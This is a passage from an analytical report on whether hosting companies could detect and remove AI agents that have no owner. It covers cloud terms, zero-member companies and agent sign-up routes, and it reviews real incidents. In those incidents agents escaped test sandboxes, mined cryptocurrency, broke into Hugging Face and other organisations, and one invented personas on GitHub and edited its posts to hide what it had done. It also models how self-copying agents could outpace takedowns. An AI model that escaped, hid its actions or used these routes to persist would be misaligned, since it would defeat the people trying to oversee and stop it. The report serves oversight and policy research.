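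Google Cloud has a longer list, which also bans spreading hoaxes and probing Google's services for weaknesses. Google has now clarified that the same rules apply when a customer uses an AI agent, but it doesn't require anyone to supervise the agent. The clause is written as if every agent were a customer's tool, so it doesn't address agents without a customer.

Elsewhere in the same document, Google bars customers of Workspace, its office software, from assigning user accounts to "business functions rather than to human beings" in order to share files. This rule doesn't cover servers, though a host could write a similar one that does.

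DigitalOcean comes closer to requiring a human. Its *Terms of Service Agreement* (2026) requires customers who use its AI features to have qualified staff review the output. Its *Service Terms* (2026) also require customers who build its AI models into a product for others to have safeguards and a way to review the output, and to take reasonable steps to label AI-generated content. An ownerless agent has no staff, so it would probably break these rules from its first day if it bought its model from DigitalOcean. If it rented only a server there and bought its model from another company, the rules wouldn't apply.

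An agent could also break the law without hurting anyone. A translation business may have to register with the authorities and pay tax, and failing to do so could count as illegal activity under almost any host's policy. But it is unclear who would owe tax on the income of an agent with no owner, and a host would have little reason to investigate.

### Who can be a customer

A contract needs at least two parties, and software can't be one of them because the law doesn't treat it as a person. But software can make a contract on someone else's behalf. The American E-SIGN Act of 2000 recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a human reviewing each step, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. When an ownerless agent opens an account for itself, there may be no such person.

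The terms of AWS and DigitalOcean both assume a human or a company.

| | AWS (2026), agreement of 1 June | DigitalOcean, terms of 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sign up | Anyone legally able to make a contract | Anyone aged 18 or over, or with sufficient legal capacity |
| Who may sign up for a company | Someone with authority to bind it | Someone with authority to bind it |
| Account details | Accurate, complete and not misleading (service terms of 11 May) | Current, complete and accurate, with changes reported promptly |
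| Who is responsible for what happens on the account | The customer, even for acts they didn't authorise, unless AWS's own breach caused them | The customer, whoever acted |
| Ending service without a reason | 30 days' notice | At any time, with or without notice |
| The customer's files afterwards | AWS keeps them for 30 days | DigitalOcean may destroy them immediately |

An agent that accepted either set of terms for itself would be making a false statement about its legal capacity. Lawyers could argue about whether this breaks the contract or means no contract exists, but the host could refuse further service in either case.

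The sign-up process doesn't test legal capacity, though. AWS asks for a valid email address and a valid form of payment, and an agent may have both. An invalid contract gives the host a reason to switch off the server, but the server keeps running until someone does. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in its *Change record* (2026) that AWS even added a rule in August for customers who haven't given a valid tax number, billing address or payment method, assigning them to a country by their contact address.

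The responsibility clauses work well for an agent that has an owner, such as the one Lan Tian described. AWS makes customers responsible for certain third parties, including their "agents". In a contract, that word normally means human or corporate representatives, but the clause is broad enough to cover software. If there is no customer, however, the clause makes no one responsible.

Under its service terms, AWS may request information about what a customer runs to check that the customer is complying with the agreement. If AWS became suspicious and asked an ownerless agent who was responsible for it, refusing to answer could break the duty to cooperate, and inventing a name would break the duty to give accurate information. A truthful answer would reveal that AWS has no valid customer. AWS could therefore gain grounds to remove an agent that had followed every rule until then, but only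 if it thought to ask.

DigitalOcean reserves the right to read any information if it reasonably believes this is necessary to investigate a possible violation of its terms. AWS accepts the usual limits on reading customers' content, so the same suspicion might lead DigitalOcean to inspect a customer's content but AWS only to send an email.

### Ending service anyway

AWS and DigitalOcean would have the legal right to disconnect a paying customer merely for being an AI. Neither company needs to show that the agent did anything wrong, so the uncertainty about conduct and capacity mostly affects how fast they can act.

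If AWS ends a contract without giving a reason, the server can keep running during the 30-day notice period. AWS then keeps the customer's files for another 30 days, and the customer can retrieve them once all bills are paid. Software can rent another server and retrieve its files within hours, so a capable agent would have ample time to move to another host, and this kind of termination would not stop it.

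AWS can suspend an account immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's use could be fraudulent, poses a security risk to anyone, or could make AWS or someone else liable. False account details would support a finding of possible fraud. Lack of an owner fits these grounds less clearly, though AWS might argue that a program nobody can control is a security risk. How much warning the agent gets could depend on whether staff treat the case as fraud or as an unusual customer they would rather not have.

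After a suspension, AWS can close the account at once if the problem can't be fixed, and otherwise after 30 days. The lack of an owner can be fixed, because AWS allows one entity to transfer an account to another under certain conditions. The agent could therefore look for a person or company willing to take over the account. A real takeover would also solve the underlying problem, because somebody would then answer for the agent. A person who only lent their name for a fee would meet the formal requirements without controlling anything.

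DigitalOcean prefers to give advance notice but doesn't have to. If it cut off an agent without warning and deleted its data, the agent would survive only if it had a copy elsewhere. Since September 2026, Google Cloud has been able to end a contract immediately over a serious breach that it reasonably considers impossible to fix, without the 30-day repair period it used to allow, according to ConductAtlas. It can also suspend customers who pay by bank transfer if it thinks they might not pay, even before a payment is late.

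These rights don't oblige a host to turn away a paying customer, and smaller hosts may have different terms.

### The three kinds of ownerless agent

An escaped agent is the easiest to remove under these rules. If it opened its own account, it probably gave a false name, and AWS can suspend an account immediately for that. If it broke into someone else's account, it violated the ban on attacking computers. If it stayed on its developer's account, the developer is still the customer and can close the account.

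If an escaped agent carries a copy of its own model, the developer can also report the weights as stolen. AWS normally gives the customer two business days to remove material that violates someone's rights. After that, AWS can remove the material itself or suspend the service. It can act without warning if the material is illegal. Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights, so a complaint about stolen trade secrets might be stronger.

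An abandoned agent may not be breaking any rule. If the owner has just lost interest, the contract is still valid and the owner is responsible for everything the agent does. When an owner dies, the contract normally passes to the estate, and the executor can close the account if they know it exists. If the customer was a company that has gone out of business, AWS may suspend the account for that reason alone.

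An abandoned agent's account tends to fall out of date. DigitalOcean requires customers to report promptly if their address changes or their card expires, which the agent can do only if it has access to the account settings. If the card fails, the host will usually suspend the server. AWS can give notice without reaching a living person, because its emails to the customer count as received when AWS sends them.

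Whether a released agent breaks the host's rules depends mostly on whose name is on the account. Suppose its creator announces that he has given up control but leaves the server on his own AWS account. He is still the customer under the contract, so AWS can hold him responsible for everything that happens on the account, including acts he can no longer prevent. He can't hand the contract over to the agent either, because AWS treats a transfer without its consent as void. Akamai likewise doesn't let customers transfer the licence to use its cloud, formerly called Linode.

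If the agent opened its own account after the release, it has the same problem with legal capacity as an escaped agent, even if it didn't give a false name. A creator who wanted to avoid both outcomes could have a company hold the account.

### A company with no human members

A company is a legal person, so it can rent a server, own money and sue. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that an American limited liability company (LLC) could give software these powers. An LLC has members who own it and an operating agreement that sets its internal rules.

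Applied to the translation agent, his method would work like this:

1. The creator forms an LLC with himself as its only member.
2. He writes an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever the agent decides.
3. He transfers the agent's money, software and hosting account to the company.
4. He resigns as a member. The company still exists, and the agent makes all its decisions.

The agent controls a legal person without becoming one. The obvious obstacle is that the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many American states have adopted in some form, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern answers that this rule isn't on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement can't change, so the creator could override it in the agreement before he leaves. Another version of the plan uses two companies that own each other,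 so that each has a member but no human owns either.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, took the argument further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He concluded that software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries. Governments, especially in the United States, often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they couldn't tell which ones had no human in charge. A company that faced a new rule could move its registration to another state or country, and some places compete for registration fees. LoPucki expected criminals and terrorists to benefit most. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a requirement to report their owners, which made the government less likely to find companies with no human in charge.

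The weakest point in Bayern's argument is the operating agreement. The uniform act defines it as an agreement of the members, so a court could decide that it stops having effect when the last member leaves. The 90-day rule would then apply. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, objected in 2019 that courts wouldn't read these laws as giving software the powers of a person when no legislature intended it. Courts tend to avoid such results, and they can order a company to dissolve. But no court seems to have ruled on a company of this kind, so Bayern's reading remains untested.

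The two-company plan avoids the 90-day rule, but a judge could still treat the arrangement as a sham. Either version needs some human help. An American LLC must keep a registered agent, a person or firm with an address in the state that accepts legal papers. It usually also has to file reports and pay fees, and the state can dissolve it if it stops doing these things. An AI agent could order and pay for these services online, which would leave records but wouldn't give the company an owner. Banks usually ask which humans own or control a company, but an agent that pays in cryptocurrency may not need a bank.

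A company without members removes most of the host's contractual objections. It could give its real name, registered address and tax number, and if Bayern is right, it can legally make a contract. It would be the only ownerless agent that could open its own account without making a false statement. If Bayern is wrong and the company dissolves after 90 days, AWS could suspend the account because its customer no longer exists, but only if AWS learned of the dissolution.

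A creator may not need anything so elaborate. He could stay on as the only member and never look at the agent again. He would then legally be the owner, and the host would see an ordinary small company, almost identical to one with no members.

### Accounts that agents can open

Until recently, an agent could get an account at a mainstream provider only by going through a process designed for people, with web forms and confirmation codes. Several companies built official routes for agents in 2026, but most of these link the agent to a human. Conway's cloud is an exception because it needs no human account.

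The route Cloudflare opened in April runs through the payment company Stripe. The user signs in to Stripe, which vouches for the user's identity. The agent picks a service from a catalogue, and Cloudflare creates an account in the user's name and gives the agent a key to it. A human has to accept Cloudflare's terms. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number. Stripe also limits the agent's spending to $100 a month per provider unless the user changes the limit.

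These steps establish who the customer is, because a named user has agreed to the contract and pays the bills. They don't ensure that the user keeps monitoring the agent, so it can still be abandoned. The spending limit would restrict an abandoned agent more than any rule about owners. At a dollar an hour for a low-cost model, $100 a month would buy about four days of continuous work. But the limit applies to each provider separately, so an agent could spread its spending across several. Stripe has since let users set their own limit for each provider.

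Cloudflare also invites other companies to play Stripe's role. Any platform with signed-in users can ask Cloudflare to create accounts for them. The identity behind such an account is only as reliable as the platform's own sign-in, and a platform that collects only an email address could confirm little about who the user is. The protocol links the account to a user, but the host may not be able to trace that user to a person.

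Cloudflare later removed the sign-up for short jobs. In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain that an agent can now put a program online with a single command and no account. Cloudflare deletes the program after 60 minutes unless someone signs in and claims it. They don't say who the customer is during that hour. An agent might try to stay online by requesting a new temporary account every hour, but its success would depend on limits that Cloudflare can change at any time. The agent would also need to keep its memory and money somewhere else, because anything in a temporary account would be deleted with it.

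Payment is becoming easier as well. DigitalOcean now has terms for paying in stablecoins, where it offers that option. Customers who pay this way still need an account with accurate details, so having a wallet would solve only the agent's payment problem.

Hosts are likely to add more ways for agents to open accounts because they want the business. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that agents working without a human present are becoming normal, and that an agent stuck at a sign-up page may take its project to another company. Cloudflare has also worked with WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, on auth.md, a method any company can adopt to let agents open accounts. These companies hope to attract agents whose owners pay, but a host that requires a human at every sign-up is less convenient for those owners too, and could lose some of them to a host that doesn't.

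## Who noticed when AI agents misbehaved on real servers?

Hosts' terms let them remove an agent once they know about it. The best evidence on whether anyone would notice one comes from incidents made public since December 2025 in which AI agents misused or broke into real systems. All of these agents had owners. They were also doing things that security tools look for, so they should have been easier to notice than a quiet agent. But a service that hosted an agent or its files gave the first known warning only twice. Victims and owners discovered the other incidents, in one case about three months late.

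### A warning from the host's firewall

Developers trained the language model ROME to work as an agent by having it attempt tasks in sandboxes (isolated test environments) and rewarding success. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, the developers met urgently early one morning because Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall had flagged a burst of rule violations by their training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

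The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred over several training runs with no regular pattern. They then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. Although none of its tasks called for it, the agent had been mining cryptocurrency on their graphics processors and had opened an outgoing tunnel from a cloud server to an outside address.

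This is the clearest case of a cloud provider's traffic monitoring catching an agent. However, the firewall flagged mining and probing, as it would have on a server hijacked by a criminal. Only the developers' records showed that an AI agent was responsible. The paper's account doesn't say when the incident happened, how long the agent had been mining before the first alert, or whether Alibaba Cloud suspended anything.

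The alert was useful because it reached people who wanted the mining to stop, which a warning sent to an ownerless agent's own account would not do.

### A victim that couldn't name the attacker

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their sandboxes, got onto the internet and looked for material that would help them pass the tests. They expected to find it at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and broke into its internal systems between 11 and 13 July.

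Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. Several signals together exposed the break-in, and the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It published the disclosure on Thursday 16 July and dated the detection to "earlier this week", so the agents probably went unnoticed for most of a weekend. It also announced improvements, including getting serious alerts to a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

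Hugging Face also tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It had to run an openly available model on its own machines instead. An abuse desk might run into the same problem.

At that point Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was or which model powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its internal systems, and its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which recounts a talk by OpenAI, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because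 the attacker had used them.

For about a week, Hugging Face couldn't identify the owner of these agents. It removed them anyway, and a host wouldn't need to know the owner's name to disconnect a server either. But Hugging Face had outside forensic specialists and a log of more than 17,000 events, and it still learned who the owner was only after the owner had investigated its own systems. If an agent had no owner, nobody would come forward, and the victim could go on suspecting that an owner was hiding.

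Expelling the agents from Hugging Face did not switch them off either. OpenAI's tests continued for almost another week, and on 19 July agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### What the owner overlooked

In its technical report on the incident from August 2026, OpenAI describes several earlier warnings. In May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages in a shared software store and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged port scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to one of the hacking tests, and colleagues on call advised them that they didn't need to stop the test.

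On 4 July the agents overloaded the software store and took it offline. This time responders found that the agents had obtained administrator access. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used, and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet. More than three weeks passed between the port-scan alert and the final shutdown of the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

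It is partly disputed how late OpenAI noticed its runaway agent. On 28 July, Seetharaman, Satter and Cai of Reuters wrote that the agency had previously reported that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. OpenAI replied that the reporting had inaccuracies but didn't name them. Its own August timeline supports Reuters on the main point, since OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in a week after it ended, although it had noticed misbehaviour inside its own network much earlier.

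Outside reviewers have checked part of this story. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days they spent at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI chose those dates, so the count leaves out agents that were active in May and June.

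OpenAI could read what its agents wrote and stop any of them, but it treated the port scanning as part of a test. A host has far less information, and M3AAWG's guidance ranks such scans lowest. A scanning alert leads to a removal only if someone thinks it is serious enough to interrupt a customer's work.

The shutdown was also incomplete at first. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the main model's family had stopped. On 29 July, they found one more version still running, with little traffic, and shut it down. They had missed it even though OpenAI owned the machines and was searching for exactly these models.

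### The hosts in between

The agents attacked Hugging Face through a server at Modal, a New York company that rents out computing power, rather than directly from OpenAI's network. A Modal customer had put an application there that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in, and the agents took it over. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face describing it as a base "for the entire campaign". The logs that Hugging Face later recovered from a code sandbox cover about four and a half days, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July.

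Of all the incidents, this one comes closest to an agent on a rented server, and the host's role is unclear. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told reporters that the agents never compromised the platform itself, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* repeats this and advises customers to require a login and limit what their servers can connect to. It doesn't say whether Modal noticed the agents, warned the customer or cut anything off.

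Modal may have had little to notice, because the application existed to run strangers' code and an attacker's code would have looked like normal use. Checking the customer's identity wouldn't have helped, because the customer was not the one attacking Hugging Face. An ownerless agent that got into a careless company's server would be hidden from the host in the same way, because the company's account would have a valid name and a working payment card.

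From 9 to 13 July the agents also kept stolen credentials and other files in somebody's account at a storage service that OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI's investigators traced the account and had the public files removed. In May, in an unrelated training run, agents had used leaked credentials to put a small program on Hugging Face's application hosting service. OpenAI describes this from its own investigation and doesn't report that Hugging Face noticed it at the time.

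### Victims that never complained

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helps run its tests, had left the connection open.

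The review began on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, 12 to 16 weeks before. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. At one organisation, the agents had got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

These victims didn't know they had anything to complain about. In another of the three incidents, an agent scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one. Anthropic doesn't mention any complaint about the scan. Somebody may have complained to the company whose network the agent was using, but if so, the complaint didn't lead Anthropic to the agent.

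One service, the public Python software library PyPI, reacted quickly when Claude uploaded a harmful package to it during one run. PyPI's automated security systems removed the package after about an hour without needing a complaint, much faster than most of the malware removals that abuse.ch timed. Before the removal, 15 real systems had run the package. But PyPI removed only the package, and the agent that wrote it was running elsewhere. Anthropic learned of the episode only from its own review.

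The same run also tested some identity checks by accident. The agent needed an email address to publish on PyPI, and a phone number to get an email address. It couldn't find a free number or the money to pay for one. The phone check delayed the agent until it found one email provider with looser rules that let it sign up anyway.

### Fake accounts on GitHub

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its agents' misbehaviour within days. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Most came from one agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented several people to argue for accepting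 it.

The incident began on 25 July, and AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through the Tor anonymity network on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The agent had turned to Tor to get around network restrictions at GitHub, so GitHub's defences indirectly helped to expose it. AISI admits that its general monitoring caught the traffic after the fact and nobody was watching the exercise as it ran.

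A volunteer maintainer of the software project had already refused the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. An agent that received a forwarded complaint might likewise cover up its actions instead of fixing the problem. This case involved one agent under unusual test conditions, so it is weak evidence of how often that would happen.

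AISI, the agent's owner, switched the agent off and then told GitHub about the accounts, which was in effect an abuse report. It did this before publishing its findings. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had violated its terms and helped remove what the agent had left behind.

### The cases side by side

The delay in the table runs from the start of the misbehaviour to the moment someone noticed it.

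| Agent and place | Who answered for it | Who noticed | Delay | Who stopped it | The host's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, on Alibaba Cloud | Its developers | The cloud's firewall, then the developers | Unknown | Unknown | Alerted the customer |
| OpenAI's agents, in OpenAI's research network | OpenAI | OpenAI | One day after the June break-in | OpenAI, about three weeks after the first June alert | None; OpenAI ran the environment |
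| The same group of tests, at Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Probably about two days | Hugging Face ended the intrusion, OpenAI the tests | Hugging Face was the victim |
| The same group of tests, at Modal | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown; logs cover 4.5 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude, at three organisations | Anthropic | Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Nobody; one agent stopped by itself | None reported |
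| Claude's package, on PyPI | Anthropic | PyPI | About an hour | PyPI removed the package, not the agent | Automatic removal |
| AISI's agents, on GitHub | AISI | AISI; a volunteer rejected the code | Up to three days | AISI, within an hour of the alert | Removed leftovers after AISI's notice |

The agents stopped for good when their owners ended the tests or the runs finished. Alibaba Cloud's firewall, Hugging Face, PyPI and the volunteer on GitHub each detected or blocked one harmful activity, but none of them is known to have shut down the machine an agent was running on. If the agents had had no owners, shutting down those machines would have been left to the hosting companies.

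### How far the cases apply to an ownerless agent

These agents ran on machines that their developers or testers had provided, or that the agents had broken into. None had rented its own server, so the incidents don't show how a company such as DigitalOcean or AWS would treat an agent that was itself a paying customer. The closest the agents came to being customers was using free accounts at PyPI and GitHub.

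Nearly everything that gave the agents away was an attack or an attempt to avoid detection, and an agent that sold translations would do neither. The sample also leaves out cases that nobody noticed, and there are signs that such cases exist. Anthropic looked for its incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one, and OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. If Hugging Face had missed it, the break-ins from April might still be unknown. Other developers may have incidents they haven't found because they haven't looked. Anthropic has urged them to carry out similar reviews, and AISI is auditing its past tests for behaviour it may have overlooked.

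None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a host removing an ownerless agent, but a host could have removed one without knowing it. If the agent ran out of money or its server drew a spam complaint, the host's records would show an unpaid bill or a suspended spammer, and nobody would have had a reason to check what the program was.

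## Can removals keep up with an agent that copies itself?

Closing a server ends an agent only if no copy is running elsewhere. An agent with several copies survives if it sets up new ones at least as fast as hosts remove the old ones. A simple model shows how the speed of removal, the number of complaints and the pace of copying interact. Its inputs are invented, so it is an illustration, not a forecast.

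Suppose a server draws $c$ complaints a day, each complaint has a chance $a$ of leading to removal, and removal then takes $T$ days. On average, the first complaint that works arrives after $1/(c \times a)$ days, so the server's mean life is

$$L = \frac{1}{c \times a} + T$$

If each copy makes $b$ new copies a day, it makes $b \times L$ on average before its host removes it. The agent is bound to die out if that average is below one, and the copies usually multiply if it is above one.

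The table assumes that half of all complaints succeed ($a = 0.5$). It compares a quiet copy, which draws one complaint every ten days, with a noisy one, which draws two a day. The slow abuse desk takes 3.1 days, abuse.ch's 2018 average for malware sites, and the fast one takes six hours. The last two columns assume that each copy creates another every two days.

| Copy | Mean life, slow desk | Mean life, fast desk | Successors, slow desk | Successors, fast desk |
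|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet ($c = 0.1$) | 23.1 days | 20.3 days | 11.6 | 10.1 |
| Noisy ($c = 2$) | 4.1 days | 1.25 days | 2.1 | 0.6 |

With the faster abuse desk, the number of noisy copies shrinks instead of growing. The faster desk hardly matters for a quiet copy, because at the slow desk it spends 20 of its 23 days waiting for a complaint that works. More convincing complaints would help more. If every complaint succeeded, the quiet copy's life there would fall to 13 days.

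Removals are also more likely to eliminate an agent while it has few copies. If each copy makes two more on average before it is removed, and the rates of copying and removal per copy are constant, an agent with one copy has a one in two chance of dying out. With ten copies, the chance is about one in a thousand.

The model's main flaw is its assumption that a host that has ignored nine complaints is as likely as any other to act on the tenth. In Canali and colleagues' test, half of the hosts never answered. Suppose instead that half of all hosts act on every complaint and the other half on none, and that a copy at an unresponsive host runs for a year before its money runs out. Even the noisy copy then lasts a mean of about 184 days if the responsive hosts are slow and 183 if they are fast.

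Measured lifetimes suggest that hosts differ in this way. If every site faced the same constant risk of removal, the mean lifetime would be about 1.4 times the median. Moore and Clayton timed phishing sites in 2007, and the mean was 3.2 times the median for ordinary sites and 6.7 times the median for the machines of one large gang.

### A gang that replaced what it lost

That gang, known as rock-phish, kept replacing the machines that hosts removed. It accounted for about half of the reports PhishTank received over eight weeks in early 2007. Its programs ran on hijacked machines and passed visitors on to a hidden central server, which held up to 20 fake bank sites. The gang also bought domain names that led to these machines. When a host removed one machine, the domain names switched automatically to others.

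In those eight weeks, Moore and Clayton counted 125 machines and 421 domain names. Hosts and registrars constantly removed some of them, but the whole operation failed only once, at the start, when all the machines that looked up its domain names went down. At all other times, between 2 and 22 machines were working.

The gang tended to add machines on days when it lost them (a correlation of 0.74), and Moore and Clayton suspect it had automated the replacement. The correlation was much weaker for domain names (0.34), which cost money and were harder to buy automatically. The gang bought new names even while the old ones worked, perhaps because spam filters had begun to block them.

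A machine lasted 7.2 days on average, so the gang could have kept roughly one running by adding one a week. It added more than two a day. Its newer fast-flux system spread 72 domain names over 4,287 machines. Moore and Clayton thought removing those machines one by one was almost entirely impractical.

On a smaller scale, the criminals behind the exploit servers studied by Nappa and colleagues and the lure PDFs studied by Stivala and colleagues also replaced what they lost. These cases show that replacement can outpace removal, but people were directing it. The rock-phish gang also had a stock of hijacked machines, whereas an ownerless agent would have to pay for each server or break into it. And the gang could restart its operation after a complete failure. If an ownerless agent lost its last copy, nobody would restart it, so it could return only if it had left a backup that started by itself.

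### What ties the copies together

An agent becomes easier to remove as it grows if its copies share a payment card, a name or a wallet, because the host doesn't have to find every copy separately. Suppose ten quiet copies run on linked accounts, and the host closes all ten when it closes one. Together they draw one complaint a day, and the first successful complaint comes after two days on average. With the slow desk, all ten are gone after about five days, compared with 23 days for a quiet copy on its own. With the fast desk, they last just over two days, so the desk's speed matters again.

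Hosts sometimes close accounts this way, as Canali and colleagues found when they lost all their accounts at three related companies within hours. But an agent can spread its copies over unrelated hosts, and then the hosts, or somebody else, must share what they know. Payments are a promising way to link the copies. If each copy funds the next from its own wallet, as Conway's design allows, an investigator could follow the transfers on the blockchain from one copy to another. A card company could see the same card used at several hosts.

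The rock-phish gang's network was easy to map from outside. Moore and Clayton started with one domain name, looked up the machines it used, then looked up the other domain names on those machines, and repeated this until they had found the whole network. Yet the companies removing it hardly worked together. The number of domain names registrars removed on a given day was almost unrelated to the number of machines hosts removed (a correlation of 0.14).

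Takedown companies refused to share their lists of phishing sites with one another because they were competitors. Light Blue Touchpaper (2009), a blog by Cambridge security researchers, named this refusal as one of the main reasons so many sites escaped removal. A company that specialised in removing ownerless agents might also refuse to share its list.

The strongest link between copies is often the model they use. If every copy calls the same model service through one account, the provider can stop them all by closing that account, however many hosts they run on. The agent could switch to another account, but it would have to open it before the first one closed. Copies that carry their own model weights can't be stopped this way, so it matters a great deal whether agents can already copy a whole model and start it on a new machine.

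### From separate skills to working copies

In 2023, AI agents could do very little of what copying themselves requires. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests it published in 2025. Agents have to get model weights, obtain computing power, start a copy on it and keep that copy running. Some tests involve passing a financial service's identity checks or buying a server from a cloud provider.

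The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at starting a copy and keeping access to it. The tests simplify the real tasks, and agents attempt each one separately. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could copy itself in reality, or would try to.

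In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested these steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent a single instruction to break into a particular server, find its login details, and install a working copy of a model there, along with the program that runs it as an agent. They had built the target website with one flaw that was fairly easy to exploit. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

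| Model doing the copying | Copied its own weights? | Working copies | Success rate, refusals excluded | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | No | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | No | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | No | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | No | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Yes | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | 16 | 33% | 27% |

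The Claude and GPT models run only on their developers' systems and had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Anyone can download the Qwen models. The 122B version needed two H100 processors, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour, and the 27B version needed one older A100, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, because a determined user can often reword the request. The lower figures in the last column may be no better a guide to an agent acting on its own, since nobody knows whether it would refuse its own plan. The samples are also small. With 48 runs, the true rate for the 27B model could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 47 per cent. But the nine-month improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance, and developers have released stronger models since.

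Air and colleagues also showed that a copy could make further copies. They rented four virtual servers from three companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and put a different flaw on each of the last three. Qwen3.6-27B broke into one server after another, and each copy started the next attack without human help. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, less than half the time that the model's fast desk needs to act on one complaint. They report this one successful chain but not how often such chains succeed.

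In the model, the copying step no longer limits growth. In a harder variant of the experiment, where the copy also had to launch the next attack, only 6 per cent of attempts succeeded. At that rate, an agent that made one attempt an hour would still make about 1.4 copies a day, enough to outpace the fast desk's removals even in the noisy case. But it would need a steady supply of servers that were as weak as those in the experiment and had a suitable graphics processor, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such targets is probably the main obstacle, but they didn't test this because their instructions named the target. Their servers also lacked the firewalls and intrusion alarms that many real companies use.

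An agent that rents its servers doesn't have to find vulnerable ones, but it has to pay. Renting one A100 costs $24 to $48 a day, so a quiet copy that lasted 23 days would spend about $550 to $1,100 on its server. It would have to earn that much, plus enough to start a successor, for the agent to keep running.

Copying weights also creates network traffic that a provider could detect. The files for Qwen3.5-122B total about 119 gigabytes. Sending them in an hour takes roughly 22,000 packets a second, three times the rise that set off a volume alarm in Miao and colleagues' 2013 tests. A similar alarm that covered ordinary file transfers would detect the copying, but it would also flag customers who move AI models for legitimate reasons. The agents also varied their methods, and some decided without prompting to download the weights from Hugging Face, as any developer might.

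### What agents do when somebody deletes their copies

Palisade's agents copied themselves because the researchers told them to. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested what agents do when copying is only one way to complete a task. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 21 models in charge of an online service on a test cluster, a group of machines managed together by software. When demand rose, the agent could add copies of itself with a command. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to create more copies than they needed. Qwen-2.5-72B created too many in all ten of its trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 in none of its ten. Adding copies is a normal response to heavy demand, so the result is better evidence about the models' restraint than about any wish to spread.

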